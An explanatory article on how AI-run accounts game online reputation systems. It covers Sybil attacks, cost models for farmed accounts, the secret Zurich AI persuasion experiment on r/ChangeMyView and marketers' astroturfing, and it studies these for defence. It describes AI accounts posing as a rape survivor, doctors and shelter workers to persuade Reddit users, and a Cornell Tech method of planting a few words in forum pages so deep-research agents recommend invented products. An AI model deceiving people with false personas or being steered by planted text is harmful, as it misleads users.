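# AI agents and reputation systems on online platforms

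## How online reputation works and what it costs to fake

A reputation system records how participants on an online platform have behaved and shows that record, usually as a number, to people deciding whom to trust. Users buy goods, take advice and accept computer code from strangers, often with little else to judge them by. The number may be an account's age, a score based on other users' votes, an average star rating or a count of accepted work. Platforms also use these reputation signals to give new powers to accounts that reach a set level, called a trust threshold, or to exempt them from checks that newer accounts face.

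Most of these systems developed on the assumption that a person was spending their own time running each account. AI agents weaken that assumption. An AI agent is a system built on a large language model that takes actions, such as posting or submitting code, with little human involvement. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop: the system plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The person or organisation that controls the agent and answers for it is its principal, and one principal can run many accounts. An account is AI-run if a language model writes most of its contributions, whether or not a person approves them. Reputation farming means building up reputation signals in order to use or sell the trust they bring. Whether it is profitable depends on the cost of raising an account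 to the threshold and the value of the resulting trust.

### What the signals measure and what they unlock

Account age measures the time since registration. By itself it shows only that the platform has not yet removed the account, so platforms tend to pair it with a count of activity. An April 2024 copy of Wikipedia's user access levels page gives the English edition's rules. An account more than four days old with at least ten edits can create articles, rename pages and edit "semi-protected" pages, which are closed to newer accounts. On certain pages, its changes appear to all readers at once, while a newer account's changes wait for a reviewer. At 30 days and 500 edits, an account can edit a further class of protected pages. The software grants both levels automatically, and even edits that someone later deleted count towards the ten. About 2.38 million accounts had passed the lower threshold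 and some 70,000 the higher one. There were 861 administrators, who can delete pages and block users, and each had to pass a public discussion in which other editors examined their record.

Reddit, a site made up of topic communities called subreddits, measures approval with a score called karma. Users vote posts and comments up or down, and Floam (2025), in *Karma Chameleons*, defines karma as upvotes minus downvotes, though Android Authority quotes Reddit's help pages as saying that karma reflects upvotes only approximately. Many subreddits block posts from accounts that have too little karma or are too new. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has a similar score called reputation, which its page *What is reputation?* describes as "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". The site long required 15 points to vote a post up and 125 to vote one down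 (Stack Overflow, 2025), and users with the highest scores get many of the moderators' tools.

Star ratings record how a buyer or seller felt about a completed deal, and they affect who gets the next deal and at what price. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two studies of the auction site eBay suggesting that negative comments lowered selling prices for some kinds of goods, while positive comments had no clear effect. Ratings are also more favourable than the trades behind them. One eBay buyer told Resnick's group that, after an accidental mix-up, the seller sent a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) recounts that later analysis found eBay feedback overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal.

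A contribution record lists the work that others have accepted. On GitHub, where programmers share and develop software together, the usual unit is the pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers may merge or reject. A merged pull request carries more information than an upvote because someone with a stake in the project decided to keep the change. If a contributor has a long record of merged pull requests, maintainers may read the next one less closely or grant commit access, which lets the contributor change the code directly.

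### One party, many identities

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants to gain influence. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by the Microsoft researcher Douceur about computer networks that protect data by keeping copies on several machines. The copies help only if the machines belong to different parties. Douceur proved that in a large network, it is practically impossible for a participant who sees only messages to establish that two identities are different parties, unless a trusted authority vouches for this.

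The only direct way to test whether identities belong to different parties is to set a task that one party could not perform alone, such as solving many computational puzzles within a time limit. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. If the tests happen one after another, the attacker can pass as any number of participants by solving a puzzle for one identity and then starting on the next.

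Attackers can still create many identities when established members vouch for new ones. If *q* members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who gets *q* identities admitted can use them to admit any number of others. Even an attacker with no more resources than the weakest member can gain multiple identities if members test newcomers at different times. For example, if there are 1,000 honest members and ten must vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and get 100 admitted.

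Reddit and GitHub have a central operator, so the proof does not apply to them directly. Their protection depends on whether the operator ties each account to one person, and an operator that opens an account for anyone with an email address does not. Friedman and Resnick noted in 2001 that free email services already let people re-register at will. Operators can still look for signs that one person controls several accounts. Wikipedia, for example, gives a few dozen vetted volunteers a tool that lists the network addresses behind an account. Such evidence catches careless attackers, and its strength depends on how hard it is to get new addresses. Douceur similarly warned that an unrelated change in how network addresses work can undo the security of systems that rely on them without acknowledging it.

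### Why newcomers pay dues

Douceur's attacker holds many identities at once, while Friedman and Resnick studied people who use one at a time and drop it when its reputation goes bad. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Each player can see the full history attached to the other's current name. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

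When players have permanent names, cooperation is easy to sustain because everyone refuses to cooperate with whoever cheated in the last round, and the average payoff is 1. This fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat, collect 2 and return as a stranger. The remedy is for veterans to cheat newcomers some of the time, which newcomers accept until they have a history of their own. Veterans then stay honest with each other because a veteran who cheated and took a new name would be treated as a newcomer again.

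The dues have a price, which falls on people who have done nothing wrong. The average payoff drops to

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

For players who stay ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), that is about 0.95, a loss of about 5 per cent. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable pattern of behaviour does significantly better. Everybody could instead trust newcomers until somebody cheats and then stop cooperating altogether, but this kinder rule works only if nobody ever makes a mistake.

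"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" also considers charging for names. An entry fee deters cheats without anyone having to mistreat newcomers, but a fee high enough to stop the rich from misbehaving shuts out the poor. The paper's preferred solution is an intermediary that issues each person one irreplaceable pseudonym per community without learning which pseudonym the person received. This is an early form of proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a different human, ideally without revealing who.

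Trust thresholds look a lot like dues for new users, and platform operators have started to complain that they keep newcomers out. In its *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025), Stack Overflow conceded that reputation requirements had once been a practical way to combat spam, but said they now hindered its efforts to be open to new members. The company gave users below the old voting thresholds a limited kind of "free vote", and dropped the 20-point requirement for its public chat rooms (Stack Overflow, 2026). Reddit also wants to rely less on karma and account age and more on its built-in anti-abuse systems, according to Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026). Social Media Today quotes the company calling such thresholds "invisible barriers" for new users.

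A second difficulty, which there was no reason to include in the 2001 model, arises if a machine can do a newcomer's work for almost nothing. Dues deter cheating because they are a burden, but they would hardly burden someone farming accounts with such a machine, while honest newcomers would still bear them in full.

### What a farmed account costs

A reputation farmer has to open accounts, wait for them to age, and contribute enough to reach the threshold. These requirements scale quite differently with the size of the operation.

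Opening an account may require an email address, a phone number or a network connection that the platform has not already flagged, and an account farmer must meet these requirements again for every account. Waiting periods, however, can run in parallel. A thousand accounts opened on the same day all turn 30 days old on the same day, so a 30-day rule delays them no longer than it delays a single account. In Douceur's terms, ageing is a test that uses up no resource, so one party can pass it any number of times at once. A waiting period still prevents an attacker from responding to the day's news with accounts made that day, and it gives the platform more time to notice something odd.

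Contributing used to take the most effort because someone had to write every comment, but language models have reduced that work. Prost starts from the premise that generative models have made plausible text nearly free to produce. Floam notes that AI lets bots write posts tailored to draw engagement, whereas older karma farms relied heavily on recycled material.

Platforms remove some of the accounts along the way, or shadowban them, which means hiding their posts from others without telling the account. The survival rate is the share of created accounts that are still usable after these filters have acted. If each account costs *a* to open and needs *m* contributions at a cost of *c* each, and a share *s* survives, then the cost per surviving account is

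$$C = \frac{a + m \cdot c}{s}$$

Dividing by *s*, the survival rate, spreads the cost of the failed accounts over the survivors. For example, an account with an entry cost of $0.50 and 100 contributions at half a cent each costs $1.00 to raise. At a survival rate of 0.38, close to the 13 accounts in 34 that survived in an experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, each survivor costs about $2.63. The other rows below change one input at a time, and all the prices are illustrative.

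| Change from the example | Cost per surviving account |
|---|---|
| None | $2.63 |
| A person writes each contribution, at $0.50 | $133 |
| The threshold rises from 100 contributions to 500 | $7.89 |
| The entry cost rises from $0.50 to $10 | $27.63 |
| The survival rate falls from 0.38 to 0.05 | $20.00 |

The $0.50 for a human contribution assumes two minutes of work at $15 an hour. At that pace, raising the threshold to 500 would add more than 13 hours of work for an honest newcomer, but it would cost the automated farmer only about five dollars.

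For given inputs, the formula gives an upper bound, because it includes the cost of all *m* contributions for every account, even those the platform bans early. If every failed account in the example had been banned before its first post, the cost per survivor would be $1.82, so the true figure lies between $1.82 and $2.63. Both figures exclude one-off expenses such as writing the software, which fall per account as the farm grows.

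The table also uses the same survival rate at higher thresholds, which may understate the farmer's costs, because every contribution is another chance to get caught. If the risk is the same each time, a survival rate of 0.38 over 100 contributions implies a risk of just under 1 per cent per contribution, and fewer than one account in a hundred would survive 500 contributions. The formula would then put the cost per survivor at about $380, or roughly $130 after subtracting the cost of posts that banned accounts never made. On this assumption, a high threshold still protects a platform, but nearly all of the protection comes from detection rather than from the labour of contributing. If instead the filters catch most bad accounts in their first few days and leave the rest alone, the table's $7.89 is closer to the true cost.

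### Fabricated and earned reputation

An account can reach a threshold through fabricated or earned reputation, and the formula does not distinguish between them. Fabricated reputation is approval that no independent person gave, as when a principal's accounts vote for one another or leave five-star reviews for sales that never took place. Earned reputation comes from people with no tie to the principal who approve of work that a machine made.

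Fabrication is the simplest form of Sybil attack, in which the praise comes from accounts that one party controls. That shared control leaves a trace, so a platform can look for the fake accounts and discount their votes, and the score then collapses. Doing this by formula alone is hard. According to Prost, Cheng and Friedman proved that no reputation formula that treats all accounts alike can be fully proof against fake identities.

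The votes behind an earned reputation are real, because readers liked the comments they upvoted and maintainers wanted the code changes they merged. Discounting suspicious votes therefore doesn't help. If the work is good, the platform even benefits from it. The danger is in what people infer from the record, for example that a human wrote the comments, or that whoever submitted 50 harmless code changes will submit another harmless one. The record may not even describe the account's current owner, since an account farmer can sell the account with its history intact.

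Some farming falls between the two. The karma farmers that Floam describes post low-effort, agreeable or recycled material, which wins real votes for very little work. On Wikipedia, a farmer doesn't need anyone's approval, because the automatic thresholds count edits whether or not anyone found them useful. Administrators can remove the 500-edit status from an account that reached it through many trivial edits, but a person has to review the edits first.

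## AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. Direct replies must challenge some part of the opinion. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards its author a "delta". Each account's deltas are public.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView without telling the forum's nearly four million members, its moderators or Reddit. They wanted to measure how well language models persuade people in an ordinary setting. Although the researchers were not trying to farm reputation, their accounts collected votes from users, so the experiment also gives some idea of how quickly AI-run accounts earn trust and how many of them a platform catches.

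### How the accounts produced their comments

The researchers, who withheld their names, described their method in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). A model first screened out any post that required knowledge of events after December 2023, because at least one of the study's models had no training data beyond that date. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing the groups by topic and readability.

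In the "generic" condition, the models received only the post's title and text. In the "personalization" condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. Both conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For the "community aligned" condition, the researchers trained GPT-4o further on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write in the forum's style.

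The models drafted 16 replies to each post. Another model then judged the drafts in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content before posting it. The reply went up after a random delay of at least ten minutes and typically about 15, long enough for a person to have written it.

### How often the comments changed minds

All three conditions exceeded the human baseline, which is the share of ordinary users' direct replies that led to a delta at any point in the exchange that followed.

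| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

Profiling the posters made no detectable difference, since the top two intervals almost coincide. Training on successful comments seems to have made the comments less persuasive. When the researchers compared the accounts with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, the personalization condition ranked in the 99th percentile, so casual commenters lowering the human average cannot explain the gap. The researchers say the accounts' speed does not explain it either, because the results held when they controlled for how soon a comment followed the post.

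These rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts that the accounts commented on, because the researchers excluded every post that was later deleted. This is arguably reasonable, since a commenter has little chance of earning a delta on a deleted post. But it also removes many failures from the count, and the researchers do not state whether they excluded deleted posts from the human baseline too.

Dividing all the deltas by all the comments gives a cruder figure that avoids the problem. The researchers told Reddit users that their accounts had earned 137 deltas, and 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025) put the total number of comments at 1,783. The resulting rate is 7.7 per cent, about half the average of the three conditions. If the conditions were roughly equal in size, the 478 retained posts produced about 70 deltas,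 and the other 1,300 or so comments produced the remaining 67, a rate of about 5 per cent.

It is less clear why there were 1,783 comments on only 1,061 posts. Follow-up replies probably explain little of the difference. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed a public archive of 1,532 of the accounts' comments and found them spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts hardly ever commented twice in the same thread. More likely, the larger total includes comments left out of the draft, which the researchers wrote while the experiment was still running. They later withdrew the paper and gave up the dataset, so outsiders cannot check. Even 7.7 per cent is nearly three times the human baseline, so the accounts were persuasive by the forum's own measure, but the draft's figure of "three to six times" the human rate may be too high.

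### Karma for invented experiences

The draft reports that the accounts earned over 10,000 combined karma, or between five and six points for each of their 1,783 comments. The true average may be somewhat higher, because 10,000 is a minimum and the researchers reported it before the experiment ended. They later reported "over 20,000 total upvotes". Both figures can be right, since karma is not a simple count of upvotes.

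At five or six points per comment, an account would pass a threshold of 100 karma after about 18 comments. The accounts that stayed in use each posted roughly once a day, so this would take less than three weeks. The accounts earned their karma without needing bought votes or upvotes from each other.

Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 per cent of the archived comments claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a traumatic experience. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape and another as an employee of a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* (2025) lists doctors, lawyers and veterans among the other roles. About 65 per cent of the comments cited personal experience as authority, and 75 per cent cited outside sources such as laws or research. Most comments in earlier samples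 of human counter-arguments from the same forum contained no claim to authority.

A language model assigned the labels, though the two researchers found no systematic errors in the 100 identity labels they reviewed. The human samples also come from different threads, so the comparison is only approximate.

The votes were real, but the accounts earned them partly through false testimony. A reader who upvotes an argument because the writer claims to work in a shelter is rewarding experience the writer does not have. An AI-run account that kept to the truth might have done worse, but the size of the difference is unknown. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with invented identities earned more karma or deltas, and the archive does not record which condition produced which comment.

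### What the filters caught and the users missed

Reddit's filters were a much bigger obstacle than its users. Reddit's automated spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the researchers' original 34 accounts. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, Washington Post, 2025) reports that this happened within the first two weeks. The other 13 were still active when the forum's moderators published the accounts' names in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) on 26 April 2025. The earlier cost example uses the resulting survival rate of 38 per cent.

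The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments", and took this as a hint that networks of AI-run accounts could blend into online communities. Their statement is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because users could not see comments from shadowbanned accounts. For most of the experiment, they could only have suspected the accounts that had not been shadowbanned. The forum's rules may also have discouraged users from voicing suspicions. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure members that Rule 3 did not forbid discussing the fake accounts in that thread, which suggests that calling another member a bot might normally break the rule. The statement also comes from the people who ran the accounts, though the moderators confirm part of it, since they learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them.

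Reddit banned 21 of the AI accounts but not the other 13, while users seem not to have recognized the comments as AI-written. Reddit's filters and the users may have been looking at different things, since users see only the text. The same process wrote the comments for all the accounts, so the quality of the writing is unlikely to explain why Reddit banned some and not others. A likelier reason is how the researchers set up or operated the accounts, although Reddit has not explained what triggered the bans.

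*We can't tell if we're being persuaded* (2025), published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, asked why Reddit waited for the moderators' complaint before banning the accounts if it could detect them during the study. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, 2025) that the platform had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Yet its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that the company had not known about the experiment. Most likely, the filters judged each account separately and nobody connected the 21 they caught with the 13 they missed. If so, Reddit stopped most of the accounts without noticing the Sybil operation behind them, and the researchers could continue with the rest.

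The timing of the bans affects how hard it is to farm karma. For this small group of accounts, at least, the risk was highest at the start. The 13 accounts that got through the first two weeks went on to post more than a thousand comments, and Reddit removed none of these accounts until the researchers came forward. If every comment had carried the same risk of a ban, Reddit would have kept removing accounts throughout the winter. A higher karma threshold would have delayed the 13 accounts but probably would not have stopped them.

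### How far this applies to a real farm

The accounts were unobtrusive. Ho reports that the 13 survivors posted 10 to 15 times a day, in a subreddit that averages about 7,000 posts a day. This must be their combined total, because 1,783 comments over four months comes to about 15 a day. An operator who wanted quick returns would post far more or run hundreds of accounts, and either might make the accounts easier for the filters to detect. The sample of 34 accounts is also small, so another batch with the same chance of survival could easily have done noticeably better or worse.

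A second difference is that people reviewed every comment before it was posted, so the accounts were AI-run but not autonomous agents. Review also costs more than generating text. If a reviewer spends one minute on each comment, at the $15 an hour assumed in the earlier cost example, each comment costs an extra 25 cents. The cost per surviving account then rises from at most $2.63 to between $27 and $68, depending on how much the banned accounts posted. A farmer could skip review, since the researchers were checking for harm rather than quality. But reviewers may also catch occasional replies that would give an account away, so the karma and survival figures might not hold without them.

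The models date from 2024. Later models write better and need less supervision, so such accounts could probably earn more karma now than these figures show. The survival rate is harder to update because it also depends on Reddit's filters. Reddit told Research Live that it had refined its automated tools in response to the incident.

### The dispute over the experiment

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators objected that the forum bans undisclosed AI content, that nobody had asked their permission, and that they would have refused it. They also accused the researchers of switching from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the university's ethics commission again. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy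 of the forum, without experimenting on its members.

The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that real manipulators would not ask for consent either. They considered the question important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also disputed that the accounts were "bots", since a person had reviewed and posted every comment. But 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* (2025) revealed that the researchers had falsely told the profiling model in its prompt that the users had given informed consent.

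The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called the study "exceptionally challenging". Its non-binding advice was to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argued in Horizons, in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), that participants must be informed of risks "even if those risks are low". The university later told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* (2025), that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the study only afterwards.

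Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more concerned about the forum itself. In a post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Gilbert asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could do its job if they did not. Karma and delta counts do not measure that trust. Once members know that some well-regarded accounts were run by machines, they have reason to doubt other accounts, including honest ones.

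Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned all the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. By the end of April the researchers had decided not to publish, and they later apologised and permanently stopped using the data. In May, Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that Reddit had also promised to do more to verify that its users are human.

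## Promotional accounts on Reddit and the platform's countermeasures

Some marketers engage in astroturfing, which means passing off paid promotion as the unprompted opinion of ordinary users. They use accounts similar to those on r/ChangeMyView, though the researchers who ran those were not selling anything.

### Why a Reddit history is worth money

An older account with some karma can post in subreddits that block newcomers, and moderators and readers are less likely to suspect it when it recommends a product. Marketers will pay for such accounts because a Reddit thread often reaches many more people than its subreddit's members.

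Users who distrust ordinary search results often add "reddit" to a query, hoping to find opinions that nobody paid for. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* (2024) described how marketers exploit this habit through what they call "parasite SEO" (search engine optimisation). They comment on Reddit threads that already rank well on Google instead of building their own pages to rank there. One YouTuber who promotes the method told viewers that an obviously commercial comment will stay up if it comes from "an aged Reddit account with a lot of trust".

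Some people get Reddit's content through chatbots. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to draw on the site's forums, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) cites an industry analysis of over four billion citations in which Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. Marketers now call the work of getting a brand into such answers "generative engine optimisation", or GEO.

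The analytics firm Promptwatch found that Reddit's share of ChatGPT Search citations fell from 3.83 per cent in late July and early August 2026 to 0.52 per cent in mid-August, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its data collection, and it found a drop of only 11 per cent in Google's AI Overviews. Some outlets attributed the ChatGPT decline to a change on 8 August in how ChatGPT writes its background searches, but Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* pointed out that this explanation does not fit Promptwatch's numbers.

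The size of the drop also depends on the question. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT searched one subreddit, looked back 3,650 days and took six of its eight citations from there. If ChatGPT keeps searching this way, a comment planted today could still appear in its answers years later.

### How few words can steer an AI answer

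Zhang's group at Cornell Tech studied deep-research agents, which run many web searches for a single question and then write a report with sources. The researchers gave three openly available agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages that the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube. The agents retrieved a few of these pages repeatedly, however the question was worded. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison group. Somebody who adds text to such a page can therefore influence answers to questions they have never seen.

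The researchers altered search results before the agent saw them, so that they could measure the effect without changing the real sites. In one test, they added 12 words praising an invented Mexican restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the search-result summary of a thread on r/austinfood. The agent's report then described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

With as few as 13 words added to one page, the altered text reached the agents in 57–76 per cent of runs. How often it then affected the report is less clear. Let *E* be the event that the altered text reaches the agent, and *M* the event that the report names the promoted product. The agents never named the product without having received the text, so

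$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[M \mid E]$$

The paper's abstract gives 38–51 per cent as the share of reports that cited the 13-word planted text. Its introduction gives the same range, but only for runs where the text got through. If the introduction is right, the share of all reports that named the product was lower, between 22 and 39 per cent.

A real marketer would face two obstacles that the test left out. The comment has to stay up long enough for a search engine to index it, and the search engine has to show that comment rather than another part of the thread. The second obstacle disappears if the agent reads the whole thread. When agents did so, the planted text made up at most 4 per cent of what they read, and 30–53 per cent of the reports that could have mentioned the product did. Zhang and colleagues could not run the full test on OpenAI's or Google's own research agents without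 planting false text on the live web. They found that 12.1 per cent of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to user-written pages, so it is at least exposed to planted comments.

*GEOHunter* (2026) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. It examined a network in China in which clients pay vendors to publish promotional articles on platforms that AI assistants search. In one campaign, 51 of the 98 references behind answers from the assistant Wenxin had titles that repeated the brand name or other wording from the campaign. However, the network published whole articles, which contain far more text than a Reddit comment.

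Health forums are an obvious target. The Cornell Tech researchers gave agents 460 questions adapted from subreddits about supplements, and altering a single page led the agents to recommend a fake compound 10 per cent of the time. Among the defences the researchers tried, discarding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, and simple detectors could not reliably identify the planted text. AI companies therefore have no easy fix, and much depends on whether Reddit and its moderators remove the planted comment before agents read it.

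### How promotional accounts build their histories

ReplyGuy, a service that 404 Media examined in 2024, was an early attempt to automate product placement on Reddit. It advertised itself as "the AI that plugs your product on Reddit" and replied to relevant threads from its own pool of accounts. Its website described a reply as an investment because future internet users would keep finding it. Reddit had banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's founder displayed as examples. The founder had made those accounts easy to detect by publishing screenshots of them, so the bans are weak evidence that Reddit could find the rest of the pool.

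The accounts that promoted UI Bakery, a tool for building in-house business software, were less conspicuous. GreenFlux's *Agentic Astroturfing Hits Reddit, UI Bakery Campaign Discovered* examined the accounts behind the month's top posts about the product. They were usually three to six months old. Before first mentioning UI Bakery, each had published a few low-effort posts, mostly cat pictures or British memes, and collected roughly 500 to 2,000 karma. The product posts told a story about a problem that a named competitor had failed to solve. Readers upvoted these posts too, so most of the accounts had between 2,000 and 4,000 karma by the time GreenFlux took screenshots.

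This is one blogger's reading of five posts and a few more from accounts that Reddit had already banned. GreenFlux did not check how many ordinary young accounts have a similar history, and cat pictures are common on Reddit. ChatGPT analyzed the posts' wording. Despite the title, the evidence doesn't show that AI agents ran the accounts, since a person could have followed the same routine. GreenFlux also declined to blame the company and suggested that a contractor or a junior employee might be responsible. Still, it would be an odd coincidence if all five of the top posts came from accounts with this history without anyone arranging it.

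Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reported that the moderators of r/Biohackers, a subreddit about self-experimentation and health, suspected sellers of peptides and hormone treatments of disguising promotion as ordinary discussion. The moderators said these companies start vague but engaging discussions that name no product, and the brand comes up later in the replies. Many of the accounts have established posting histories, and some may belong to real people whom the companies pay. One moderator said of identifying such posts, "A lot of it has become pattern recognition." In June the subreddit restricted both subjects to weekly threads. This also prevented honest members from starting separate posts about them, but it did not require anyone to work out which accounts were fake.

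Some marketers are open about promoting brands on Reddit. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM gets brands into AI answers, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the agency's Reddit posts within a day. Reddit had since removed some of those posts. Ahmed treats removals as routine: "We just need to keep pushing out good new content". Some of ReachLLM's clients have also created and now moderate their own subreddits. As moderators, they set the entry thresholds and decide which comments stay up, so they have little need for farmed accounts.

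### What accounts, comments and votes cost

The table shows some of the price lists that sellers publish, collected on 2 November 2026 for Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

| Item | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| New Reddit account | $0.09 |
| Reddit account registered in 2022 | $0.56 |
| One upvote | $0.02 |
| One comment from an aged account | $0.20 |
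| One post from an account at least two months old with over 500 karma | $15 |

An account from 2022 costs only 46 cents more than a new one, as would be expected if sellers can age many accounts at once. A platform that raised its minimum account age from a few days to several years would shut out many honest newcomers but add less than half a dollar to the price of a fake account, at least until higher demand used up the sellers' stock of old accounts.

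Buying a single post from an account with karma costs far more than buying an old account. Price lists alone don't show why. The seller may be charging for the work of earning the karma, or for the risk that Reddit will ban the account over the post and the seller will have to build up another.

The new account also costs much less than the 50 cents assumed in the earlier example, which lowers the cost per surviving account from $2.63 to $1.56. This figure still assumes a survival rate of 38 per cent, which is generous, because accounts that a seller registers in bulk may well be easier to detect than the 34 that the Zurich researchers used.

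Quality probably varies widely. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh found a different seller asking $9.99 for one comment and $699.99 for a hundred, also from "real, aged accounts". That is 35 to 50 times the price in the table for what sounds like the same service. Perhaps the expensive comments survive longer, or perhaps buyers do not compare prices. These are only asking prices, and nobody has published a test of how many of these comments and votes Reddit leaves up.

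Many platforms text a code to confirm a new account, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell access to numbers that can receive it. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of these verifications on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The averages give more weight to offers with more verifications in stock, according to the index's *Methodology*. University of Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification to buy them.

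When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's over 90 per cent. Much of the difference depended on whether the vendor used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to block. If a vendor keeps the money for failed attempts, a 21 per cent success rate means each successful verification costs nearly five times the advertised price.

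The announcement gives no price for Reddit accounts, but one of its findings probably applies there too. Before national elections, prices rose by 12 per cent for Telegram accounts and 15 per cent for WhatsApp accounts, while the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp show a user's phone number, and hence the country, so a convincing local account needs a local number. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can discuss American politics without most readers noticing where it was registered. Reddit users do not see each other's phone numbers either, so strict SIM rules in one country would do little to protect Reddit users there from accounts registered elsewhere.

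### Brand mentions in knife subreddits

Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors, studied who makes the recommendations in "buying threads", where somebody asks what to buy. He collected 6,675 posts and 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives and used a small language model to record which brands each comment named. Most evidence about promotional accounts starts with accounts that somebody already found suspicious, but Vijeh did not select accounts on that basis.

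Vijeh first used the sellers' descriptions to decide what a paid campaign should look like. A few accounts would write a disproportionate share of the brand mentions in buying threads, and they would name the same brand nearly every time. They would also be new or have hidden histories, post little, and stay mostly within the knife subreddits.

Vijeh ranked the 987 accounts with ten or more comments by how often they named a brand, giving more weight to accounts that kept naming the same one, and took the top 5 per cent, or 49 accounts. These wrote 11.3 per cent of the 1,471 brand mentions in buying threads. To estimate the share expected by chance, Vijeh left every mention in its thread and shuffled the account names among the mentions 1,000 times, keeping each account's total number of mentions the same. In the shuffled data, the 49 accounts' share averaged 7.9 per cent.

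The accounts were therefore more active in buying threads than their overall habits would predict, but only by about 50 mentions, or roughly one per account. For one brand of chef's knife, the same group wrote 31 per cent of the mentions, against 8 per cent expected by chance. This larger gap is harder to dismiss, although with many brands in the data, one may look extreme by luck. The result also depends on having enough data. An earlier version of the test, with about 800 mentions, found 7.6 per cent against an expected 7.1, which was no clear excess.

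Vijeh then looked at the 49 accounts' full Reddit histories, expecting accounts in a paid campaign to be young and have narrow interests. The histories went back 4.5 years and covered 66 subreddits, the same as in a comparison group. Others can't recompute this result because Vijeh did not publish the usernames, but they can recompute the buying-thread result from the published data.

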